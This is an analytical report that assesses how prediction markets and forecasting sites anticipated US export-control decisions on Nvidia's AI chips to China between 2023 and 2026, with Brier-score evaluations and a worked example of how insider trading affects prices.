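A trade on Kalshi is harder to explain by Trump's public post, because it came hours earlier. *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return* (Shalev, 2026) reports that somebody bought 300,000 contracts on Huang in a single second at 4:10 p.m. on Sunday. The contracts cost $39,000, or 13 cents each, and paid $300,000. Nvidia's filing dates the reinstatement to that same Sunday. But the buyer has not been identified and may have made a bold guess.

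The consumer group Public Citizen called for an investigation of other bets, including one in which an account that had been idle for almost a year staked about $18,000 and cashed out for more than $128,000. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, conceded that nobody could tell from the bets alone whether the traders had inside information, as Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026) reports.

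### How inside information changes a price

Someone who knows that an event will happen can profit by buying Yes at any price below $1, fees aside. These purchases use up the cheapest offers and push the price towards $1. Other traders notice and raise their estimates. But they cannot tell an insider from an optimist, so they also have to protect themselves against losing money to an insider.

Consider a market maker, a trader who posts both a bid and an ask and hopes to earn the spread. She thinks an event has a 10% chance. One in five of her customers knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Out of 1,000 customers, 100 arrive when the event is going to happen and 900 when it is not:

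| | Customers who buy Yes | Customers who sell Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Event will happen (100) | 20 insiders + 40 others = 60 | 40 others |
| Event will not happen (900) | 360 others | 180 insiders + 360 others = 540 |
| Chance of the event, given the trade | 60 / 420 = 14.3% | 40 / 580 = 6.9% |

To avoid losing money on average, the market maker has to sell for at least 14.3 cents and buy for no more than 6.9 cents. If half of her customers were insiders, those limits would be 25 cents and 3.6 cents. Fear of insiders widens this spread, which makes the price harder to interpret and drives away traders who have no inside information.

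Each purchase also multiplies her odds on the event by 1.5, so 11 purchases in a row would raise her estimate from 10% to just above 90%. If she believed only one customer in a hundred was an insider, the same rise would take about 220 purchases. An insider can therefore trade on a secret without revealing much of it if other traders do not suspect that an insider is present.

Some economists welcome insiders because they make prices more accurate. But insiders profit at the expense of the people who trade against them, and an official who delays or leaks a decision to profit from a bet harms the public. US commodities law, which governs Kalshi's contracts, bars federal employees and members of Congress from trading on non-public information they acquire through their work, so an official at the Bureau of Industry and Security could not lawfully bet on a chip rule the bureau was about to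 release. The law also bars others from trading on confidential information they obtained by deceit or have a duty not to use, which could cover an Nvidia employee. Someone who overheard the news by chance and had no such duty might be free to trade.

Enforcement depends on knowing who placed a bet. On the day of Huang's return, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced new reporting rules for certain event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the reporting changes start on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The rule might not reveal who owns anonymous accounts on Polymarket's main site, which sends American customers to a separate US exchange.

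### Prices that become useful too late

Inside information about a decision can't make a price more accurate until the decision has been made. Trump told CNBC on Monday that he had convinced "them" the day before. If the decision dates from Sunday, as the filing indicates, even traders who learned of it immediately had less than a day to act before the filing became public at 8:57 a.m. on Monday. The table shows the prices at different times and the Brier score for each as a forecast of Huang's return.

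| Time (US Eastern) | Contract | Chance of Huang's return | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov | Polymarket, return by 30 Nov | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| 22 Nov, 4:10 p.m. | Kalshi, next chief executive | 13% | 0.76 |
| 22 Nov, evening | Polymarket, next chief executive | 11% | 0.79 |
| 23 Nov, after 2 a.m. | Polymarket, return by 30 Nov | 3% | 0.94 |
| 23 Nov, early morning | Polymarket, next chief executive | 19% | 0.66 |
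| 23 Nov, after the announcement | Polymarket, next chief executive | 97% | 0.001 |

The last score is nearly perfect, but by then the news was already public. Chip policy can cause equally abrupt price moves, such as a 72-point jump in Kalshi's contract on the H200.

How long insiders can trade before the public learns of a decision depends on how the government makes and announces it. Officials told Nvidia about the H20 licence requirement six days before the company disclosed it, so an informed trader could in principle have moved a price almost a week ahead of the public. Insiders have no such head start when a president decides and posts within the same hour. A supplier that needs two weeks to redirect a shipment gains little from a few hours' warning, so it should judge a market by how accurate its prices were two weeks before past decisions, rather than on the final morning.

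## Judging forecasts of tighter controls, 2023 to April 2025

Three decisions between October 2023 and April 2025 did the most to restrict what Nvidia could sell abroad, and forecasting sites recorded very little about any of them in advance. The table shows the surviving records for the two cut-off dates.

| Decision | First credible sign | Announcement | Forecast before the first sign | Forecast before the announcement |
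|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls extended to the A800 and H800 | Late June 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 | None: the question opened on 7 July | Question open, but its published result (10%) dates from November |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 19 Dec 2024 at the latest | 13 Jan 2025 | None found | None found |
| H20 licence requirement | Before April 2025 | 15 Apr 2025 | None found | None found |

### The October 2023 update

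The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia could therefore leave the computing power of the A800 and H800 almost unchanged and reduce only the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. It shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

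In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), the strictest controls now applied to a chip if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a chip scoring exactly 1,600 would need an area of more than about 270 square millimetres to avoid those controls (1,600 / 5.92 = 270). The new test reached well beyond the chips that train the largest models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it covered high-performing gaming chips, and Nvidia (2023) listed its RTX 4090 gaming card among the affected products.

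Good Judgment Open opened its question on the A800 on 7 July, after the *Wall Street Journal*'s June report. The question drew 51 forecasters and ended with a crowd forecast of 10%. It resolved No, even though BIS announced the restriction 24 days before the 10 November deadline.

A restriction counted only from the effective date of a published rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave that date as 16 November, and Export Compliance Daily as 17 November. Either way, the rule took effect about a week too late to count.

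No is the better reading of the criteria, because the government accelerated the licence requirement for one company and did not change the date in the published rule. There is a case for Yes, because from 23 October Nvidia needed a licence to send an A800 to China, which is what the question's title describes. The order of that date made Nvidia comply at once for its data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more, including the A800, and Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that the controls "took effect Monday".

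The final forecast of 10% therefore earns a Brier score of 0.01. The forecast would have earned 0.81 if the order to Nvidia had counted. Neither score is a good measure of foresight, because forecasters already knew the rule and its effective date by November. The remaining 10% may reflect doubt about whether the order would count.

Even the crowd's forecast from 16 October, the day before the announcement, would need careful interpretation, because it would combine the chance that BIS issued a rule with the chance that the rule took effect by 10 November. A forecaster who was certain a rule was coming, but expected BIS to give companies 30 days before it took effect, should have answered close to zero.

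### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier controls applied to China and a limited list of other countries. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips to any country, unless an exception applied, as Nvidia (2025) told its investors that January. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains the exceptions, which depended on which of three tiers a country belonged to.

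Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, which could import chips almost freely. Tier 3 consisted of countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and BIS would by default deny applications to supply them.

Most countries fell into Tier 2, including India, Switzerland and Yemen. Each could import computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A Tier 2 company that met strict security conditions could accumulate up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. BIS set the caps in total processing performance, so they allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS equated 50,000 H100s with about 22,000 of the newer B200s.

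The rule also required US cloud companies using its general authorisation to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. It introduced the first export controls on AI model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. These controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

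Outsiders could tell that more controls were coming. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, CSIS wrote that further updates were "evidently still to come". Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, published blog posts about the framework on 19 December and 5 January. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit there. 19 December is only the latest plausible date for the first sign of the framework, because a blog post by an affected company is neither a report based on inside sources nor an official document. Reporters may have had the story earlier.

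There is no known market on whether the Biden administration would issue the AI diffusion rule. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025) covers only whether the rule would survive once issued.

A forecaster in early January had good reason to expect the rule to be published. The administration had about two weeks left, an affected company was already fighting the plan in public, and, as CSIS pointed out in December, the first Trump administration had also made major changes to chip controls in its final months. It was much harder to forecast whether companies would ever have to comply. The 120-day delay put the compliance date at 15 May, almost four months into the next presidency, and Nvidia wrote in its filing that the requirement would apply "unless modified". Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was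 rescinding the rule.

### The H20 and the week of 9 April 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to pass the October 2023 tests, so the government used a different test to stop its export. In its April filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. Interconnect bandwidth is the link speed that BIS had removed from its general test eighteen months earlier. The requirement covered China, the other countries under US arms embargoes, and companies headquartered in any of them.

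Observers had expected such a restriction for months. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for it in February, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled American ones, and Reuters had reported that the administration was considering it. In *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Feng and Allyn (2025) wrote that chip industry insiders widely expected the controls. They also cited The Information's finding that leading Chinese technology firms bought $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of the year to stockpile before a ban.

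That buying is the closest thing to a market forecast of the H20 ban, but it cannot be converted into a probability. A firm that needs the chips anyway loses little by ordering them early, so it might stockpile even if it thought a ban only 30% likely. The $16 billion also probably includes orders that Nvidia never filled. Nvidia (2025) recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter ending 27 April, all before the ban, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

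Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket appear to have had no question on an H20 restriction before the government restricted the chip. The Manifold market on the H20 opened only after the government cleared sales again in July.

On Friday 4 April, Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. On Wednesday 9 April, Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put the H20 controls on hold. Two sources familiar with the plan told them that the controls had been ready to take effect as soon as that week, and one said the change followed Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. The table compares what the public could read with what Nvidia later disclosed about its private contacts with the government.

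| Date in 2025 | Public information | What officials told Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 9 Apr | NPR reports that the White House has put the controls on hold | The H20 needs an export licence |
| Mon 14 Apr | Commentators still describe the retreat as fact | The requirement will last indefinitely |
| Tue 15 Apr | Nvidia discloses both messages | |

NPR's story and the first official notice carry the same date. Nvidia declined to comment to NPR. *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) still argued against a retreat on 14 April, but by then the government had either abandoned the retreat or never made one.

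Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) dates the government's notice to Monday 14 April, which fits Nvidia's account if Bloomberg meant the second message. Nvidia's filing is better evidence for the first message, because the company took part in the conversation and can face legal action for misleading its investors.

NPR's sources may still have been right, though nothing on the public record settles the matter. The White House may have paused the plan after the dinner and changed its mind by Wednesday. Or the pause may have applied only to a published rule, while BIS went ahead with a requirement for Nvidia alone. A third possibility is that the notice of 9 April was provisional. The message of 14 April slightly supports this, because officials would have had less reason to tell Nvidia that the requirement was indefinite if they had made that clear five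 days earlier.

A careful forecaster who read the NPR story should have lowered the chance of a ban substantially without treating the matter as closed. Suppose that she had put the chance of an H20 licence requirement by the end of June at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. She judges that a story like NPR's is four times as likely to appear if no requirement is coming as it is if one is. Her odds fall to 7 to 12:

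7 / (7 + 12) = 37%

These inputs are illustrative, but there were several reasons not to go much lower. The sources described a hold, which the president could lift at any time. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the hold. Senators from both parties still wanted the restriction. Feng and Allyn also reported that staff losses at BIS had slowed work on the controls, but the shortage matters less when the agency can notify one company instead of writing a rule, as it had done with Nvidia in 2022 and 2023.

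The legal grounds were also available. Just before Nvidia's disclosure, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in an analysis that existing rules on Chinese supercomputers allowed BIS to stop H20 exports by letter. The government then told Nvidia that its reason was the risk of the chips being used in a Chinese supercomputer.

A forecast of 37% would have scored 0.40. Someone who took the retreat as settled and said 5% would have scored 0.90. A forecaster who never saw the story and stayed at 70% would have scored best, at 0.09, but ignoring a detailed report from two informed sources is still not a sensible policy.

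The people closest to the business also seem to have been surprised. Fortune (2025) reported that the supposed pause had surprised many in the industry, who had expected tighter controls. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, told Fortune (2025) in May that the licence requirement had left Nvidia "a little blindsided". Nvidia complained in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had no grace period in which to sell its inventory, and it wrote off $4.5 billion.

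### RAND question 1554

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question 1554, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, covered controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing and AI model weights in 2025. One participant's record on the site shows part of the question's history. On 9 May 2025, three weeks after the H20 ban became public, the consensus forecast was about 55%, while this participant's was 34%. By about 11 December, the consensus had fallen to 10%. The final crowd forecast was 5%, and the question resolved No.

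The title refers to 2025 as a whole, but the criteria required an effective date between 1 May and 31 December. This rules out the H20 requirement, which Nvidia dates to 9 April. The criteria also excluded controls limited to a single country or entity. The H20 requirement covered the whole group of arms-embargoed countries, of which CSIS counts 24, but the government imposed it through a notice to one company, so it would probably have failed the "single entity" condition even with a later date.

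The guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 is a closer case because it came within the question's dates. No was still the right resolution, since the question required the government to "implement" new or expanded controls, and guidance explains how BIS reads rules already in force. The case for Yes was weaker. The criteria accepted an official BIS announcement as proof of a new control and did not mention guidance, so new warnings to exporters could arguably have counted as an expansion. The RAND Forecasting Initiative removed this ambiguity when it wrote question 1679 that November, which required a legally enforceable rule and expressly excluded non-binding guidance.

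Compliance with the Diffusion Rule was due to start on 15 May, but this would not have resolved the question as Yes either, because the criteria for chips required restrictions beyond those of 13 January.

The fall from 55% to 10% looks like a crowd learning that the administration had lost interest in new controls. Most of it could have come from the calendar. On 9 May the question had 236 days left to run. If a qualifying control was equally likely to arrive on any of those days, a 55% chance over the whole period means a 45% chance of getting through it without one. With 21 days left and still no control, the chance of a Yes would be:

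1 − 0.45^(21/236) = 7%

A forecaster whose only policy news between May and December was that no new control had arrived should have ended near 7%. The crowd was at 10%. Its later forecasts score well (0.01 for the 10%, 0.003 for the final 5%), but they were easy to make. The May consensus scores 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The lone participant's 34% scores 0.12.

### Controls on AI software and cloud computing

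Two Metaculus questions covered restrictions beyond chip sales. The user will_aldred (2024) set a deadline of the end of 2024 for question 20880, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*. The 48 forecasters finished at 1%, and the question resolved No. Their score is almost perfect, but a 1% forecast in the last days of December mostly reflects that nothing had happened yet.

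Metaculus question 17102 was whether the United States would enact export controls on some generative AI software before 2026. In about September 2025, the forecast was 65%. The Diffusion Rule, published in January, had already put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department had since announced that it would not enforce them. If weights count as software and publishing a rule counts as enacting it, the event had already happened and the forecast should have been close to 100%. Otherwise, the administration that had just abandoned those controls would have had to enact new ones within about four months.

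A 65% forecast could easily combine those two readings. Suppose forecasters thought it 60% likely that the January rule would count, and otherwise saw a 10% chance of a new control in time. Their combined forecast would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64%. On those assumptions, 60 of the 64 percentage points reflect doubt about the wording rather than what forecasters expected Washington to do. In any case, the 65% figure cannot be a forecast of the Diffusion Rule, because it dates from eight months after the rule appeared.

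Low forecasts of sweeping restrictions were common in this period. On Manifold's *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, about the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, traders put the chance of such a ban in 2025 at 3%. Low forecasts could be wrong, however. In early 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked which allies would join the American chip controls of October 2022. A country counted as joining if it announced that it would adopt even some of the measures, and President Biden had already met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers to discuss the controls. The crowd's final forecast was 51% for Japan and 12% for the Netherlands. Both joined, so the forecasts' Brier scores were 0.24 and 0.77.

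## Judging forecasts of looser controls, May to November 2025

Between May and August 2025, the Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, promised to license the H20, and then demanded a share of the proceeds. Manifold has a forecast that probably predates the first decision. No site appears to have forecast the other two.

| Decision | First credible sign | Announcement | Formal act | Forecast before the first sign | Forecast before the announcement |
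|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule | 7 May at the latest | 13 May | Rule in force from 19 Nov 2026 | Probably 66% that Trump would keep the rule (undated) | No dated price found |
| Assurance on H20 licences | None found before the announcement | 14 July | Licences in August | None found | None found |
| 15% of H20 revenue from China | *Financial Times* report, by 12 Aug | Trump's confirmation, by 12 Aug | None by 28 Aug | None found | None found |

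### The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

In April seven Republican senators publicly urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The decision to scrap the AI diffusion rule leaked on 7 May. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) cited a source familiar with the matter, who also said that new guidance would follow within a few months. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) welcomed the news in a statement the same day. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced its plan to rescind the rule, according to CSET.

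The leak correctly reported the decision to rescind but gave the wrong day, Thursday 8 May, so a contract on rescission "by 8 May" would have resolved No. Jenner & Block wrote in late May that the department planned to publish a notice formalising the rescission "shortly", but the rule that did so took effect eighteen months later.

Manifold's question on whether Trump would "broadly maintain" the Diffusion Rule had criteria that could be applied despite this delay. It was to resolve Yes if the administration kept the rule's core elements through July 2025 with only minor changes, and No if it rolled back major parts, materially reduced their scope or enforcement, or replaced them with a fundamentally different framework. One commenter pointed out that a failure to enforce the rule would be enough for a No, whatever the plans for a replacement. The creator resolved the question No on 2 August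 because BIS had rescinded the rule in May and had not replaced it with anything similar.

An early price on Manifold implied a 66% chance that the rule would survive, after six people had traded a total of 484 mana, the site's play money. By the close, the price was 3%, with 14 traders and 5,602 mana of volume. The early price has a Brier score of 0.44 and the final price 0.001, but the final price required no foresight because it came more than two months after the announcement.

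The 66% figure is undated but probably comes from before the leak, since few people would have bet at that price on a rule the government had publicly disowned. Still, a market with six traders can stay wrong for a while. All the trading behind the 66% came to less than half of the 1,000 mana Manifold gives each new user, and more than 90% of the market's total volume came later.

Even taken at face value, 66% does not mean that traders expected Trump to like the rule. Suppose a trader thought it 95% likely that he would change it at some point, 60% likely that any change would come by the end of July, and 60% likely that the change would be a major one. The chance of a No would be:

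0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 34%

That leaves 66% for Yes. An analysis on the law and policy site Just Security early in 2025 treated it as almost certain that Trump would walk back or adjust the rule, but the market could still have resolved Yes if he only adjusted it. The figure for timing is the weakest part of this calculation, because companies had to comply from 15 May, which gave the administration a strong reason to decide before then. A trader who raised that figure to 90% would have put the rule's chance of survival at about 49%.

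### Whether a new president made the reversal easier to foresee

In January 2025, forecasters had several reasons to expect the Diffusion Rule to fall. The administration that wrote it was leaving office, large American companies opposed it, and the new administration would have to decide what to do with it by the compliance date. Traders had also already bet on a similar reversal. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024), on whether Trump would repeal or modify Biden's executive order on AI before 1 May 2025, opened four days after the presidential election and drew $38,220 in trading. Trump repealed that order, which was further evidence that the Diffusion Rule might fall.

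Forecasters had much less evidence for predicting the H20 decision. Trump's own officials had imposed the licence requirement in April on security grounds, so a forecaster had to expect them to set aside their own argument by July, within three months and with no deadline to force the issue. The reported hold on the controls in April showed that the White House could waver, but not when it might reverse the requirement.

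The change of president should therefore have helped forecasters, but there is little sign that it did, because the one early price available implied a less than 50% chance of what actually happened. Trump's party also included many supporters of strict controls on China, and Manifold's background text for the question listed the rule's national security purpose among the reasons the new administration might keep it.

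### Forecasts of a replacement rule

The administration said in May that it would replace the Diffusion Rule with something simpler. RAND question 1554, on new or expanded controls in 2025, would have counted a replacement that added restrictions. The consensus was about 55% on 9 May, two days after the leak. Another participant's record in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the consensus was still about 56% on 31 July.

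The calendar alone should have lowered it. With 153 of the 236 days left, the calculation used earlier for December gives:

1 − 0.45^(153/236) = 40%

The consensus was 16 points higher than that. Forecasters may have believed that the promised replacement was getting closer. Jenner & Block told companies to prepare for new controls "of one kind or another" and warned them not to mistake the repeal for a general loosening. Or many participants may have stopped paying attention. The one who entered 34% on 9 May had not revised it seven months later, according to that person's page in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. A pooled forecast moves slowly if enough people leave their forecasts unchanged.

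Either way, a forecast of 56% gets a Brier score of 0.31, worse than a forecast of 50%. Forecasters may also have given too little thought to what a replacement would look like. Lawyers at Jenner & Block described several possibilities. A stricter worldwide licensing system would probably have counted as a new control, and measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia might have too. Deals with individual governments would not have counted, nor would a rule that was merely less demanding for exporters than the January one. So even a forecaster who was sure of a replacement could have had good reason to answer below 50%.

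### The July assurance on the H20

No leak seems to have preceded Nvidia's blog post of 14 July, so the two cut-off dates are the same. A forecast made on 13 July would have been a proper test of foresight.

The public clues at that point were ambiguous. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* links the assurance to an earlier White House meeting with Jensen Huang. But Huang had also dined at Mar-a-Lago on 4 April, five days before officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, so news of a meeting was weak evidence that controls would loosen.

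The trade talks were a better clue. Policy experts quoted by the data company S&P Global saw the H20 decision as an exchange for China's resumption of rare earth exports. Fortune (2025) described related concessions, with China approving more permits to export rare earth magnets and Washington lifting curbs on chip design software and jet engines. Someone following those exchanges had a reason to raise the odds that Washington would allow H20 sales. But the pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and a forecaster could reasonably have thought that the concessions on software and engines were enough to secure the rare earths.

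Manifold's question on whether Nvidia would be blocked from selling the H20 at the end of August stood at about 20% in early August, with 15 traders and 576 mana of volume. The question opened after the July reversal, so traders were forecasting only whether the government would follow through within about six weeks on what it had just promised. Their forecasts can't show whether anyone foresaw the reversal.

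That was still uncertain, given reports that BIS had stalled on thousands of applications. The 20% could have reflected a delay in the paperwork, a reversal of US policy, or doubt about whether "legally prohibited" described a chip that needed a licence nobody had yet received. Chinese resistance was irrelevant because the criteria concerned only American law. The price should have dropped almost to zero on 8 August, when it became public that the Commerce Department had begun issuing licences.

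The Manifold price later fell 10 points to 10%, by which time the market had 19 traders and 668 mana of total volume. The fall took 92 mana of trading, less than a tenth of what a new user receives. A No resolution gives Brier scores of 0.04 for the earlier price and 0.01 for the later one. Comparing these with the 0.44 for the Diffusion Rule is unfair to the traders in that earlier market, who had to predict a reversal before anyone in government had announced it.

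Searches have found no H20 question that opened before July. The related markets Manifold listed beside its TSMC question around that time covered Taiwanese tariffs, Chinese AI models and a Chinese ban on iPhones, but not H20 licences. Such a list shows only a small selection of markets, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Real-money traders eventually got a contract with "H20" in its title, on whether Nvidia would say the word during its earnings call on 19 November. The price rose 11.5 points in a day to 100 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket. An exchange can settle that contract from a transcript within minutes, whereas a contract on licences depends on an agency that does not routinely announce them. This may help explain why nobody offered a licence contract in the spring.

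### The 15% share

The *Financial Times* reported in August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China, as S&P Global (2025) relayed on 12 August. According to *Nvidia to pay U.S. 15% on H20 chip sales to China* (de Sa-Mota, 2025), by that morning Trump had confirmed Nvidia's share at a press conference and said that Huang had negotiated it down. This left little time to open a market between the leak and the confirmation.

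The government took no formal action that month. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 August that the government had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving the money and had published no regulation, while Nvidia warned investors that the arrangement could lead to litigation. A question about whether the government would "impose" a 15% charge by the end of August would therefore have been hard to settle.

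Nobody appears to have forecast a revenue share. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* called the fee unprecedented and "an unexpected turn". The legal bars to such a charge gave experts good reason to consider it unlikely, and may have made them less likely to think of it at all.

The effect of such an omission depends on the type of market. In a Yes-or-No market on whether BIS would grant an H20 licence, the arrangement would not have changed the result. Traders who bet on Yes would have been right, but an investor who relied on the price would have overestimated how much Nvidia would keep from each sale.

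A market with several outcomes can fail more seriously. Suppose that in July an exchange had listed these:

- BIS refuses licences: 30%
- BIS grants licences without conditions: 50%
- BIS grants licences with limits on buyers or quantities: 20%

The prices add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to licences granted in return for payment. A trader who expected such a deal could not buy a contract on it. Once the deal emerged, the exchange would have had to interpret one of the listed outcomes loosely or cancel the market. An "other" option avoids this problem and lets traders estimate the chance of an unlisted outcome, but nobody would have known from a price of, say, 15% on "other" to prepare for a fee.

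The closest real-money contract found so far was Polymarket's contract on whether Trump would impose a tariff on semiconductors by 31 August. It settled at No, according to Orrery's *Trump imposes tariff on semiconductors by August 31?*. A trader who correctly believed the president wanted the government to take a cut of chip sales, and bought Yes as the closest match, would have lost the whole stake.

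The sums involved were small. Built In suggested that the 15% fee could bring in billions of dollars. According to S&P Global, Nvidia had expected about $8 billion of sales in a single quarter before the April restriction, and 15% of that is $1.2 billion. But Nvidia earned only roughly $60 million under the August licences, and 15% of that is $9 million. The fee mattered more as a precedent, because it gave forecasters a reason to include payment among the possible terms of any later approval. Trump attached a 25% charge when he allowed H200 sales that December.

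### Talk of a reduced Blackwell

On 12 August Trump told reporters that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its computing power removed, according to the market news service MNI's *Huang In Talks w/Trump Admin On Selling Blackwell Chips To China*. Nvidia was preparing such a chip, the B30A. It reportedly ran at about half the speed of the B300, the company's main Blackwell chip, which put the reduction at the upper end of Trump's range.

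Calling the B30A "reduced" is slightly misleading. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that it was expected to offer half the B300's performance at half the price. A Chinese company could then buy two B30As for the price of one B300 and have roughly the same capability.

Rhodium Group argued that Washington seemed ready to replace the fixed limit in earlier controls on chips for China with a "sliding scale" that would permit better Nvidia chips as Chinese ones improved. It based this on the Trump administration's argument that a fixed limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could match it. This was the most farsighted forecast of the period, and the H200 approval in December fits it well. But Rhodium gave no probability or date, so the forecast's Brier score can't be calculated, and for part of the autumn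 it looked wrong.

Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October and agreed on a one-year trade truce that left AI chip controls unchanged. Fortune (2025) reported that many American officials had feared Trump would concede Blackwell chips in a deal. That fear had also helped motivate a bill that would require chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill. Three days after the meeting, Trump said China could buy older Nvidia chips but not the most advanced ones.

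On about 6 November, The Information reported that the government would block the scaled-down chip. Three people familiar with the matter told it that the White House had informed other agencies of the decision, according to *Nvidia says no active talks on selling Blackwell chip to China* (de Sa-Mota, 2025). *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) presents this as Trump backtracking within four days, but the two positions are compatible if Trump did not regard a new Blackwell model as an older chip. The block required no new rule, since the existing performance thresholds still kept the H100, H200 and B200 out of China that month (S&P Global, 2025).

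Manifold had two questions on whether Washington would let China buy these chips. One covered the B200, a full-strength Blackwell, before the end of 2025, and the other covered any Blackwell chip, including the B30A, before May 2026. Their prices appear in the lists of related markets beside the TSMC question. The lists are undated, but they can be ordered by the TSMC market's volume, since a market's volume can only grow.

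| Volume of the TSMC market | TSMC ban in 2025 | B200 permitted by end of 2025 | Any Blackwell permitted before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,066 mana (around July) | 53% | Not listed | Not listed |
| 1,937 mana | 30% | 8% | 35% |
| 2,387 mana | 20% | 8% | 47% |
| About 6,200 mana | 3% | Not listed | 11% |

The 3% price on the TSMC question came late. The first column of prices shows that around July, when Washington was clearing the H20, Manifold's traders thought the government was slightly more likely than not to restrict all of TSMC's advanced AI chip sales to Chinese companies. Their forecast may have been reasonable, since an administration that wanted China to depend on Nvidia could have cleared the H20 while stopping TSMC from making rival chips for Chinese designers.

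Permission to buy the B200 in 2025 would also have satisfied the broader Blackwell question. The gap between the two prices is therefore the chance that some Blackwell chip would qualify by the later deadline without the B200 being cleared in 2025. That gap grew from 27 points on one Manifold list to 39 on the next, while the B200 price stayed at 8%. Traders seem to have taken talk of a reduced chip seriously without expecting Washington to release the full-strength one. The later fall to 11% on Manifold would fit the news of the White House's decision, but the fall is undated and may equally have followed some other event.

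Fortune (2025) reported that Trump excluded Blackwell when he approved the H200 on 8 December. The 8% forecast on the B200 therefore has a Brier score of 0.006. That is a good score, but the forecast was fairly easy because the chip was already banned, the deadline was near and Trump had only talked about selling a weaker version. Neither Manifold question covered the older, less powerful H200, so a trader who expected Trump to allow a better chip than the H20 could have been right and still lost both bets.

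## Judging forecasts of H200 and Blackwell sales, December 2025 to December 2026

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He had discussed the idea with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), and he imposed a 25% charge and limited sales to "approved customers". Searches have found no forecast of this decision. The known questions on chip sales that autumn covered Blackwell chips.

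Forecasters left a fuller record of the year that followed, shown here beside the main events.

| Date | Event | Forecast on record |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | None found |
| 13 Jan 2026 | BIS issues the case-by-case rule | None found |
| 7 Feb | | Manifold: 11% that Washington permits any Blackwell chip before May |
| 14 Mar | Metaculus deadline passes with no better chip permitted | Metaculus: no dated probability found |
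| 14 May | Reuters reports US clearance for about ten Chinese buyers | |
| 18 May | | Polymarket: 10% that Trump announces relief by 22 May |
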